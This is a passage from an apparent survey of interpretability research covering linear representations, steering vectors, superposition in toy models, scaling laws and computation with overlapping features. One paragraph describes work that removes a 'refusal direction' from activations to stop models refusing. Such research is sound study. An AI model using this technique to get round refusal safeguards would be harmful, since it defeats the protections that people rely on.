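However, the proofs by Park, Jiang and their colleagues apply only to the last layer, where inner products become probabilities. Lee and colleagues observe that probes and steering usually work best in the middle of the network, at layer 15 of 28 in one broad comparison, and that several of the known non-linear representations were found at the last layer. Another explanation would apply at any depth. Later layers read information from earlier ones by taking inner products, so training may favour features that a single inner product can retrieve. Lee and colleagues regard this idea as largely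 speculative.

How often a fact appears in the training text may also affect whether a linear map can recover it. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map could take a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive. Countries often appear with their capitals in the training text, while companies rarely appear with their chief executives. Nobody has shown that this difference in frequency is the cause.

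### Turning a slogan into a test

The weak form of the hypothesis is very hard to refute. If a researcher finds a feature with no direction, a defender can answer that the hypothesis covers only some features. Results from one model also may not hold in the next, because each model has its own representation space. Lee and colleagues conclude that the usual formulations aren't scientific hypotheses. They propose specifying the model, the location inside it, the feature and the dataset, then claiming that some weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant, predicts the feature on that dataset with an error below a stated limit. Whether the network uses the feature is a separate question, and testing it requires an intervention.

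The Othello probes show why the feature has to be fixed, and the GloVe scores show why the dataset does too. Many papers break this rule by citing the hypothesis to justify probes, steering or other linear tools when the supporting evidence comes from a different layer or feature.

Even with those four things fixed, two researchers could mean different things by "the direction". Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in when two representations count as the same. Suppose someone doubles the first coordinate of every activation vector and adjusts the later weights to compensate. The vector (5, 3) becomes (10, 3), and the writing vector for "cat" becomes (2, 0). The first coordinate of the reading vector has to be halved, making it (0.5, −1), so that it still gives 2. The angle between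 the writing and reading vectors has gone from 45 to 63 degrees, though the model's behaviour has not changed.

If this stretch only changes how we describe the model, then the model does have a writing vector and a reading vector, but the angle between them depends on the description. Claims about cosines hold only if the permitted changes are limited to rotations and uniform scaling, and claims about lengths require excluding scaling too. Sometimes the architecture determines which changes are permitted. An attention head compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by inner products, so stretching the queries along one axis and shrinking the keys along it by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. The stretch can change the ordinary angles between queries, so those angles aren't properties of what the model computes.

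The work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues shows how easily one study can shift between a vector and a direction. They added a vector to make models refuse, where its length matters, and removed the component along the same vector to stop them refusing, where only its direction matters. Yao and colleagues don't dispute either result, but they object that speaking of a single "refusal direction" conflates the different claims the two results support.

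### Atomic features

Fixing the model, layer, feature and dataset makes each claim testable, but it splits the hypothesis into thousands of separate claims, and confirming one gives little reason to believe another. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) instead build a theory from the general hypothesis. They assume that there is a fixed, very large set of features, that each text uses only a few of them, and that the features' directions are arranged so that different small combinations always produce different vectors.

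Their main theorem is that this set is the only efficient one. Suppose each text uses at most $k$ features, and every combination of $k$ features occurs, with enough variety in the strengths. Then no other well-behaved set can describe all the vectors exactly while using fewer than $k$ features per text. A set with fewer features in total must use at least $2k$ for some texts. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The new word replaces two words with one, but a tree without a sidewalk then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". They call the features in the efficient set atomic.

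The theorem doesn't prove that real models have atomic features, and its conditions are demanding. Real text doesn't contain every combination of features. For example, "jazz" never occurs without "music". Peng and colleagues acknowledge that when one feature always accompanies another, the directions are no longer strictly unique, although the inputs on which each feature is active are still determined.

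To get predictions, they prove that if a set too small to hold all the atomic features describes the vectors nearly as well as any set of its size can, it should recover the most common features. They test this with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The vectors come from two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Many researchers expected the learned directions to be unstable, with broad ones splitting into narrower ones as the dictionary grew.

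About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 directions had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in each of five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. The median for principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, was 1%. Broad and narrow categories, such as those for cities and species, were both easiest to find in the two largest dictionaries. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and then came back, as the theory predicts.

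These predictions could easily have failed, so their success supports the theory. But the theorem guarantees far fewer stable directions than the experiment found. For one plausible distribution of feature frequencies, the guaranteed number grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. Much of the stability could therefore come from something other than the proven mechanism. Peng and colleagues have also not yet tested the residual streams of language models, where most of the claims about directions apply.

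### When steering vectors fail

If concepts are directions, adding a concept's direction to a model's activations should change the model's behaviour. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the standard justification, in which linearity explains why the addition affects the output and causal separability explains why, in the ideal case, it doesn't affect other concepts. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the effect was roughly proportional to the amount added for multipliers between −1 and 1, and tapered off beyond that.

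For many behaviours, though, steering is unreliable. The usual method, contrastive activation addition, uses prompts paired with two answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. It computes the difference between the two answers' activation vectors for each prompt, then averages these differences to get a steering vector. Earlier work had found that a vector that works on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two groups of answers were well separated along the average difference. Vectors built with different styles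 of prompt pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well, so successful steering doesn't identify one true direction for a behaviour.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search for predictors to six models and 38 datasets. They built each steering vector from half of a dataset and used the other half to measure steerability, which is how much the model's preference for the target answer rises as the multiplier increases. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

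$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{|\mu|^2}{V_+ + V_-} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the steering vector and $V_+$ and $V_-$ are the total variances of the activation vectors within the two groups of answers. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall.

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with steerability, by model | Correlation with finding the true direction, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Gap between the two groups relative to their spread | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.91 |
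| Alignment | How closely individual differences follow the average | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity | How few random dimensions suffice to separate the groups | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many independent ways the differences vary | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.42 |

The last column comes from artificial vectors that Bhattarai and Alhanai built by adding known feature directions, to compare the recovered steering vector with the true one. The signal-to-noise ratio tracked how closely the two matched, but it was only weakly related to the number of other active features (a correlation of −0.33) and unrelated to the largest overlap between directions. This suggests that steering fails mainly when the recipe finds the wrong direction.

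The artificial data was built with a true direction, so the experiment can't rule out that some behaviours have none. Braun favours that explanation, arguing that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviours. More examples would average out random noise around a real direction, but they wouldn't help if a behaviour has no single direction or if a second feature regularly accompanies the first. The results are also correlations, and Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice questions.

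*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures on individual prompts into four geometric clusters. The most common cluster contains 30–90% of failures, depending on the model family. In these cases, the prompt's activation vector points away from the steering direction before steering is applied. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt, but the steering vector could also be wrong for it. In another 10–27% of failures, the network is so sensitive to small changes at the steered layer that steering has almost no consistent effect. These shares are rough because the clusters are only moderately distinct.

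## Superposition: representing more features than dimensions

If a network gives each feature its own direction and represents more features than it has dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. The overlap causes interference, so the arrangement is useful only if the features' values can still be recovered.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions. The first is interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with at least one other direction in the set. The second is recoverability: a single decoder can estimate every feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. They score the decoder on each feature by the share of the variance it explains,

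$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (z_i - \hat z_i)^2}{\text{variance of } z_i} ,$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's true strength and $\hat z_i$ is the decoder's estimate. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average. At a tolerance of 0.1, every feature has to score at least 0.9.

"Cat" and "happy" from the previous section meet both conditions, even though two features fit easily into two dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore also count recoverable features per dimension. This number can exceed 1 only if some of the features' directions overlap.

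### Polysemantic neurons

Much of the interest in superposition comes from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, such as poetry and dice. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied superposition as a possible explanation for these neurons in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). If a layer has more features than neurons, and every feature affects at least one neuron, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition.

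Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "poetry" along (1, 0) and "dice" along (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees turns them into about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now responds to both poetry and dice. But the inner product of the two directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so reading along either one still gives that feature's exact value. The neurons are polysemantic only because the features no longer line up with the axes.

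Training can also produce polysemantic neurons in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights sometimes pushed several features toward the same neuron in such networks, and noise or a penalty favouring sparse activity could then keep them there. So neurons that respond to several things are weak evidence of superposition. Finding more recoverable features than dimensions would be much stronger evidence, but that is hard in a trained language model without a full list of its features.

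### Two small examples

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. Its strength, $z_1$ or $z_2$, is 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise. The network writes the first feature along +1 and the second along −1, so the activation is the single number $h = z_1 - z_2$. The decoder uses a ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), a common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. It estimates the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

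| Active features | Probability | $h$ | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 and 0, both correct |
| First only | 4.75% | 1 | 1 and 0, both correct |
| Second only | 4.75% | −1 | 0 and 1, both correct |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 and 0, both wrong |

The average squared error for each feature is 0.0025, and each feature's variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The decoder therefore explains about 95% of the variance (1 − 0.0025/0.0475). For any probability $p$, the explained fraction is $1 - p/(1-p)$, which approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

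No linear read-out can explain more than 50% of a feature's variance, however rare the features are, because the other feature contributes half of the variance of $h$. The best linear estimate of the first feature is $0.05 + h/2$, which gives 0.55 when only the first feature is active and −0.45 when only the second is, though the correct values are 1 and 0. Thresholding this estimate at 0.5 still correctly detects whether the first feature is active, except when both are. The threshold is nonlinear and does the same job as the ReLU. A low score for a linear estimate therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

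The network could instead use its one dimension for the first feature and always estimate the second as zero. The total squared error would then be $p$ = 0.05, compared with $2p^2$ = 0.005 for sharing. Sharing has the lower error whenever each feature is active less than half the time.

The second example returns to the three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them as colours, with red along (1, 0), green along (−1/2, √3/2) and blue along (−1/2, −√3/2). The inner product of any two is −1/2. If only red is active, at strength $t$, the three read-outs are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so recovery is exact at any strength.

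If red and green are both active at strength $t$, their read-outs are each $t/2$ and blue's is $-t$. The decoder detects the right two colours but estimates them at half strength. Equal amounts of all three cancel to zero, and unequal mixtures can be ambiguous too. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) produces the same vector as a salmon pink with (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two colours are ever active, though, each vector corresponds to only one set of strengths, and a better decoder than the ReLU could recover them exactly.

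With yes-or-no features that are each active 5% of the time, the ReLU decoder explains about 97% of the variance here. That is slightly more than in the first example, where the features were more tightly packed.

### The 2022 toy model

These examples show that superposition can work, but they use directions chosen by hand. To test whether training would find such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues built a small network that compresses a list of $m$ feature strengths into $d$ coordinates, and trained it to reconstruct the list from those coordinates.

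For each training example, the researchers draw the strengths at random. Each is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The network combines them into $h$ as the linear representation hypothesis describes, then reads each feature along its own direction, adds a constant and applies a ReLU:

$$h = \sum_j z_j a_j , \qquad \hat z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i \cdot h + b_i) .$$

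Training adjusts the directions $a_i$ and the constants $b_i$ to reduce the loss

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(z_i - \hat z_i)^2 ,$$

averaged over examples. The importance $I_i$ sets how much an error in feature $i$ costs. In a real network, some features help prediction more than others.

In one experiment, the network had 20 features of steadily decreasing importance and five dimensions. Without the ReLU, it always learned the five most important features and ignored the rest, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were usually active. As they became sparser, it represented more than five, at first by arranging the less important ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

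The reason is easiest to see when only one feature is active, which is the most common non-empty input when features are very sparse. If feature $i$ has strength $z$, the loss is

$$I_i\left(z - \mathrm{ReLU}(|a_i|^2 z + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left((a_i \cdot a_j)\,z + b_j\right)^2 .$$

The first term is the error on the active feature, which falls when the network represents that feature well. The second is the error from interference on the inactive features. A negative overlap adds nothing to this second term, since the ReLU turns it into zero. A slightly negative $b_j$ also removes small positive overlaps, but it makes active features look weaker. Without the ReLU, overlaps of either sign add error, and representing more features than dimensions never reduces the total loss.

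#### Dropping, sharing or keeping a dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They kept the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, along with the sparsity of both. A network could leave out the second feature, use the whole dimension for it, or store both features in opposite directions, as +1 and −1.

The yes-or-no features from the first example give a rough idea of where these outcomes meet. Ignoring a second feature of importance $I$ costs $Ip$, while sharing costs $(1+I)p^2$, because both estimates fail when both features are active. Sharing is cheaper when

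$$p < \frac{I}{1+I} .$$

A feature a tenth as important as the first is represented alongside it only if each is active less than about 9% of the time. At that threshold, the best of the three arrangements changes, and the length of the second feature's direction jumps from zero to its full value. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and their trained networks also appeared to switch abruptly.

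However, their calculation compared only those three arrangements. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for a version without the constants and found that when both features are important and often active, the network can also point them in the same direction and read out a blend.

A related model by Scherlis and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues describe, generalizes the role of sparsity. In this model, features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is high when a feature is usually inactive and occasionally large. A yes-or-no feature meets this condition if it is active less than about 21% of the time. Even then, only features of intermediate importance share dimensions, while the most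 important ones get their own and the least important get none.

#### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

When all features are equally important and equally sparse, the trained directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of the space as

$$D_i = \frac{|a_i|^2}{\sum_j (\hat a_i \cdot a_j)^2} ,$$

where $\hat a_i$ is $a_i$ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes the feature itself. For the pentagon in an earlier section, the squared overlaps with the other four directions add up to 1.5, so each feature gets 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5 of a dimension. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few such fractions.

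| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions used | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The 30 dimensions split into small, mutually perpendicular subspaces. The features in each subspace formed a single shape, and each feature interfered only with the few others in its subspace. Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity.

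Making one feature in a pentagon rarer moved the others closer to it. When that feature became rare enough, the network dropped it, and the remaining four formed two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly specific to their model. A model by Scherlis and colleagues, which uses a different loss, often puts features into one large block instead.

Superposition also made the toy networks easier to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. An attacker can slightly change many other features, and because the features overlap, the changes add up in the read-out of an important one. Vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

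### Features that occur together

In most of these experiments the features were independent, but in real text "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. Elhage and colleagues tried a few simple correlations. When features always occurred together, training tended to make them perpendicular. If there was too little room for that, it put them side by side, and with even less room it merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other, which makes sense because this arrangement fails only when both features are active.

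In March 2026, Prieto and colleagues trained the 2022 toy model on features with correlations from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of", and divided the text into about 1.6 million passages of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each word was a feature with value 1 if it appeared in the passage and 0 if it didn't.

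The resulting directions clustered by meaning, with verbs, proper names and sports terms in separate groups. The months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones. "Christmas" lay near "December". When a passage contained both words, the interference between them raised the estimate for "Christmas", which helped recover the right value. When a passage contained all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled.

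No two months were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of their variance. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. The 50% limit in the first example does not apply here because it assumes independent features. In a network with 800 dimensions, they found that the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. They used a lenient threshold, counting a word as recovered if it scored at least 0.5.

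Recoverability is an average over the data, so a feature can pass the test and still be hard to read in an unusual context. For the word "Beatles", the network explained more than half of the variance in real passages but almost none when "Beatles" was the only word in the input. The surrounding words improved the estimate in 81% of the passages that contained it, so the network was partly inferring "Beatles" from words that usually accompany it, such as the band members' surnames.

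Clustering was strongest in narrow networks. The groups were distinct at 200 dimensions and had faded by 800, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires each direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about $m$. Using the correlations instead can bring the total down to about $d$, which is a tenth as much with 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions. Weight decay favours this second solution because its weights are smaller.

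This could explain why related features cluster in language models, which developers usually train with weight decay. However, the toy network only has to reproduce its input, while a language model also has to compute with its features. Networks trained to do arithmetic can arrange numbers in a circle even when the numbers in their training data are uncorrelated, so finding a circle doesn't show how it arose.

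### From partial to full representation

A toy network with a few features may also behave differently from one with thousands. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (September 2026), Guo, Liu and Gore trained the same kind of model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied its width.

In narrow networks, some features had vectors of substantial length and others had vectors of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the width grew, the first group expanded smoothly until it included every feature. Superposition was present throughout, since the number of represented features always exceeded the number of dimensions.

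Guo and colleagues explain the change by comparing two costs. Dropping a feature costs an amount proportional to $k/m$, the chance that it is active, regardless of width. Keeping it adds interference. Once the network represents all the features, the cost per feature is proportional to

$$\frac{k^2}{m\,d}\,\log\frac{m}{k} .$$

The two costs become comparable at a critical width of about

$$d^* \sim k \log\frac{m}{k} ,$$

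up to a constant factor. With 50 of 10,000 features active, the expression gives about 265. Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and adding dimensions reduces it only slowly. Above it, interference dominates, and the loss falls roughly as $1/d$. If some features are rarer than others, the network represents the rarest last, so full representation requires more width.

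The number of features matters much less than the number active at once. With a million features and 200 active, the expression gives about 1,700, well under the 4,096 coordinates of many small language models. That suggests such a model has room for all million features. But nobody knows the right values of $m$ and $k$ for a language model, and real features aren't independent or equally frequent.

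Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved a related result for yes-or-no features and the toy model's ReLU decoder. If the directions are spread evenly enough and fewer than about $d/\log m$ features are active, the decoder identifies exactly which ones are active for nearly all random combinations. Their guarantee for every combination requires a much lower limit of about $\sqrt d$ active features.

Guo and colleagues didn't test their prediction on language models, but they cite Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. The narrow models' loss stopped improving below a critical width given by the same formula. Sarkar and Deka attribute this to dropped features.

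### A possible explanation of scaling laws

Larger language models predict text better. The part of their loss that depends on model size is roughly proportional to that size raised to a negative power. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that superposition causes much of this pattern.

They used the toy model again and controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay. With weak superposition, the network represents about $d$ features and ignores the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, adding up the frequencies beyond the first $d$ gives

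$$L \propto d^{-(\alpha - 1)} .$$

The loss then follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do, and its exponent depends on the data.

With strong superposition, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from interference, which grows with the squared overlap between directions. For well-spread directions, the squared overlap averages about $1/d$ at width $d$, so doubling the width should halve the loss. This held in networks with 10,240 features, where the loss fell as $d^{-1.01}$, $d^{-1.0}$ and $d^{-0.89}$ for three quite different patterns of feature frequency. Only very uneven frequencies changed the exponent much.

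Liu and colleagues then examined real models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its scoring vector as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/d$, though the data were noisy. On four collections of text, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $d^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$. Published results for Chinchilla, a series of models that DeepMind used to study scaling, gave an exponent of −0.88.

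If feature frequencies resemble word frequencies, weak superposition can't explain these exponents. A word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so $\alpha = 1$. The loss under weak superposition would then fall only with the logarithm of the width.

The overlap measurements add little support because random directions give the same $1/d$, so the result would appear whether or not training had packed the tokens efficiently. Tokens are also a poor substitute for a model's internal features, which may be far more numerous. The models Liu and colleagues compared differ in depth as well as width, so some of the improvement could come from more layers.

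Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, try to separate these effects by fitting

$$L = \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_d}{d} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + L_0 ,$$

where $\tau$ measures the amount of training, $\ell$ is the number of layers, the $c$'s are fitted constants, and $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable. For Pythia, they had only six models with which to estimate the width, depth and $L_0$ terms, and they concede that the evidence on width is less conclusive than the evidence on training time. The Chinchilla models cover a wider range and also fit the formula. In these main fits, though, they fixed the exponents in advance, which shows that the data are compatible with $1/d$ but doesn't measure the exponent independently.

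A loss proportional to $1/d$ could also have another cause. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier model in which many parameters perform the same function with independent errors, and averaging over them gives the same law. They doubt that this explanation applies to language models. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support a connection between superposition and scaling but do not establish the mechanism.

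The more common explanation is that scaling laws come from the data. If skills or facts have power-law frequencies and models learn the common ones first, the loss follows a power law whose exponent depends on those frequencies. Liu and Gore predict that, over a wide range, changing the frequencies would change the constants in their formula but not the exponents. Training models of several widths on text with deliberately altered frequencies could test this, but they leave such controlled experiments to future work.

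## Reading and computing with features that overlap

The number of features an activation vector can usefully hold depends on the decoder that reads them. The simplest decoder is a single linear map, which reads each feature with a fixed vector. An MLP neuron does slightly more, because it also adds a constant and applies a function such as the ReLU. A much more powerful decoder searches for the fewest features that could have produced the vector.

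In the colour example from the previous section, the ReLU decoder estimated red and green at half strength when both were active. A decoder can recover both exactly by searching for the non-negative strengths that produce the same vector with the smallest total. If red and green both have true strength $t$, the strengths $(t+c,\ t+c,\ c)$ for red, green and blue give the same vector for every $c$, because the three directions sum to zero. Since strengths can't be negative, $c$ must be at least 0, so the total, $2t+3c$, is smallest at the true strengths, where $c$ is 0.

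### Searching for the sparsest explanation

Trying every small set of features would take far too long with a million features to choose from. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, replaces this search with a problem that computers can solve efficiently. Among all the lists of strengths that reproduce the vector, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum:

$$\min_z \sum_i |z_i| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_i z_i a_i = h .$$

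Garg and colleagues start from a classical theorem about this method. With suitable directions, it recovers the strengths exactly whenever at most $k$ features are active, and the width it needs is only a constant times

$$k \log\frac{m}{k} .$$

The proof depends on showing that two different lists can't produce the same vector. If each list has at most $k$ nonzero strengths, their difference has at most $2k$, and the network would have to map that difference to zero for the vectors to match. This can't happen if the map roughly preserves the length of every list with up to $2k$ nonzero entries. For random directions, the chance of badly distorting the lists on any one set of $2k$ features shrinks exponentially with $d$. There are roughly $(m/k)^{2k}$ such sets, so a width proportional to the logarithm of that number, $2k\log(m/k)$, is enough to avoid bad distortion on all of them with high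 probability. A somewhat stricter version of the condition ensures that the list with the smallest sum is the right one.

A single neuron can't run this search, but several layers might approximate it. Matching pursuit, a simple method, finds the feature with the largest inner product, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoders of a related kind. A transformer could therefore run such a search, but the proof doesn't show that training produces one, and each round would take up layers that the model could use for something else.

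### What a linear map can guarantee

A linear map can also read far more features than there are dimensions, but it tolerates far fewer active at once. Suppose that each feature has a unit-length direction, which also serves as its reading vector, and that no two directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$. If at most $k$ features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, their combined interference can't exceed $k \times \varepsilon/k = \varepsilon$. The earlier count of nearly perpendicular directions then gives a sufficient width of

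$$d = \frac{4k^2 \ln m}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement can do much better. For a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$, any linear decoder that works for every combination of $k$ features needs a width of at least a constant times

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k} .$$

This holds even when reading and writing vectors differ, so the proof uses the $m \times m$ table of inner products between every reading vector and every writing vector, rather than relying on two writing vectors being too close together. The table's diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank is at most $d$. Noga Alon proved that a table with such a diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if $d$ is too small, every group of about $m/4k$ features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$.

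We can link every two features that interfere this much. Turán's theorem implies that if every group of that size contains a link, there must be many links in total. Some feature's reading vector must therefore pick up interference from at least $2k$ others. At least $k$ of these push the reading in the same direction, and activating those $k$ together gives an error above $\varepsilon$.

The table evaluates the three expressions for a million features, using natural logarithms.

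| Active features ($k$) | Sparse search, $k\log(m/k)$ | Linear map, lower bound | Linear map, sufficient, $k^2\log m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 920 | 20,000 | 140,000 |

These numbers leave out constants and the dependence on $\varepsilon$, so they are not actual widths. With both included, at a tolerance of 0.5, the sufficient width for a linear map is 22,000 for 10 active features and 2.2 million for 100. The 2.2 million figure is useless because a million dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own. The lower bound also requires a condition on the tolerance that does not hold for 100 active features among a million, so the 20,000 only illustrates the rate of growth.

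Adding a constant and an activation function to the linear map barely helps detect features. Suppose a neuron's output is positive exactly when a feature is present. Common activation functions such as the ReLU never fall as their input rises, so the weighted sum inside the neuron must be higher for every vector with the feature than for every vector without it. A threshold on the weighted sum would detect the feature equally well. Garg and colleagues prove that detecting yes-or-no features with thresholds requires a width that grows almost as $k^2$. The ReLU can still estimate a feature's strength better on average, as it did for two features sharing one dimension.

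### Most combinations are easier than the worst

The $k^2$ comes from insisting that the decoder work for every combination of features, including the $k$ that interfere most with the feature being read. Vompa asks for less: choose the active features first, draw all the directions at random, and require every feature's error to stay below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Most of the interference then cancels, which leaves the usual noise of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With no other noise in the vector, a sufficient width is

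$$d = \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta} .$$

For a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 1,500 dimensions for 10 active features and 15,000 for 100. A vector with 4,096 coordinates can have 26 active features. The required number of dimensions now grows in proportion to $k$, as it does for sparse search, although any particular set of directions will still fail for some combinations of features.

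Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved limits for the ReLU decoder that show the same gap. Solved for $d$, the limits are about $k^2\log m$ for every combination of features when the directions are random, and about $k\log m$ for nearly all random combinations.

### Storing features and computing new ones

So far the decoder has only recovered features that an earlier layer wrote. A network also has to compute new ones, for example by combining "French" and "recipe" into "French recipe". This is a logical AND, and a neuron can compute it from overlapping directions. If the neuron's input weight vector is the sum of the two features' directions, its inner product with the activation vector is about 2 when both features are present, 1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. A threshold between 1 and 2 therefore makes the neuron activate only when both are present.

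Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, worked out how wide the vector must be for all such ANDs to come out right on a typical input. With a million features and 10 active, their formula gives about 2,200 dimensions for a threshold of 1.5. Raising the threshold to its best value, about 1.63, reduces the width to about 1,400. A higher threshold helps because about 10 million pairs have exactly one active feature and could cause a false alarm, while only 45 pairs have both features active. The formula is exact only in the limit of large $m$ and $k$, so these widths are approximate.

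A vector of fairly ordinary size could therefore support about 500 billion ANDs. But each AND has its own neuron in this calculation, and no layer has 500 billion neurons, so the limit comes from the weights rather than the activation vector.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, turned this bottleneck into a theorem. A network with $d$ neurons per layer can store exponentially many features in a layer, but it can compute at most a constant times

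$$\frac{d^2}{\log d}$$

new ones. The proof is easiest to follow for a network that only has to rearrange $m$ features, moving each one's value to another feature's direction. There are $m!$ possible rearrangements, and each needs different weights, since a network with the same weights always computes the same function. Specifying one rearrangement takes $\log_2 m!$ bits, or about $m\log_2 m$. A fixed number of $d \times d$ matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of $d^2$ bits, so $m\log m$ can't exceed a constant times $d^2$. The same argument applies to an ordered list of ANDs, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that make mistakes on a limited share of inputs.

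Specifying a rearrangement of a million features takes about 18.5 million bits. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, so it would have to store slightly more than one bit per weight. A 4,096-dimensional space can hold far more than a million nearly perpendicular directions if the allowed deviation from perpendicular is large enough.

Shi and colleagues point out that the theorem limits architectures that must be able to perform any task in the family, given the right weights. A single task with a regular pattern may need far fewer neurons. The limit seems relevant to language models because they have to learn many arbitrary associations, but nobody has shown that what they compute has the form the theorem requires.

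### Many ANDs with shared neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) describe one such regular task, computing the AND of every pair of features, in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. In their simplest construction, each feature has its own input. Each neuron sums a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are active. The AND of two features is read by averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

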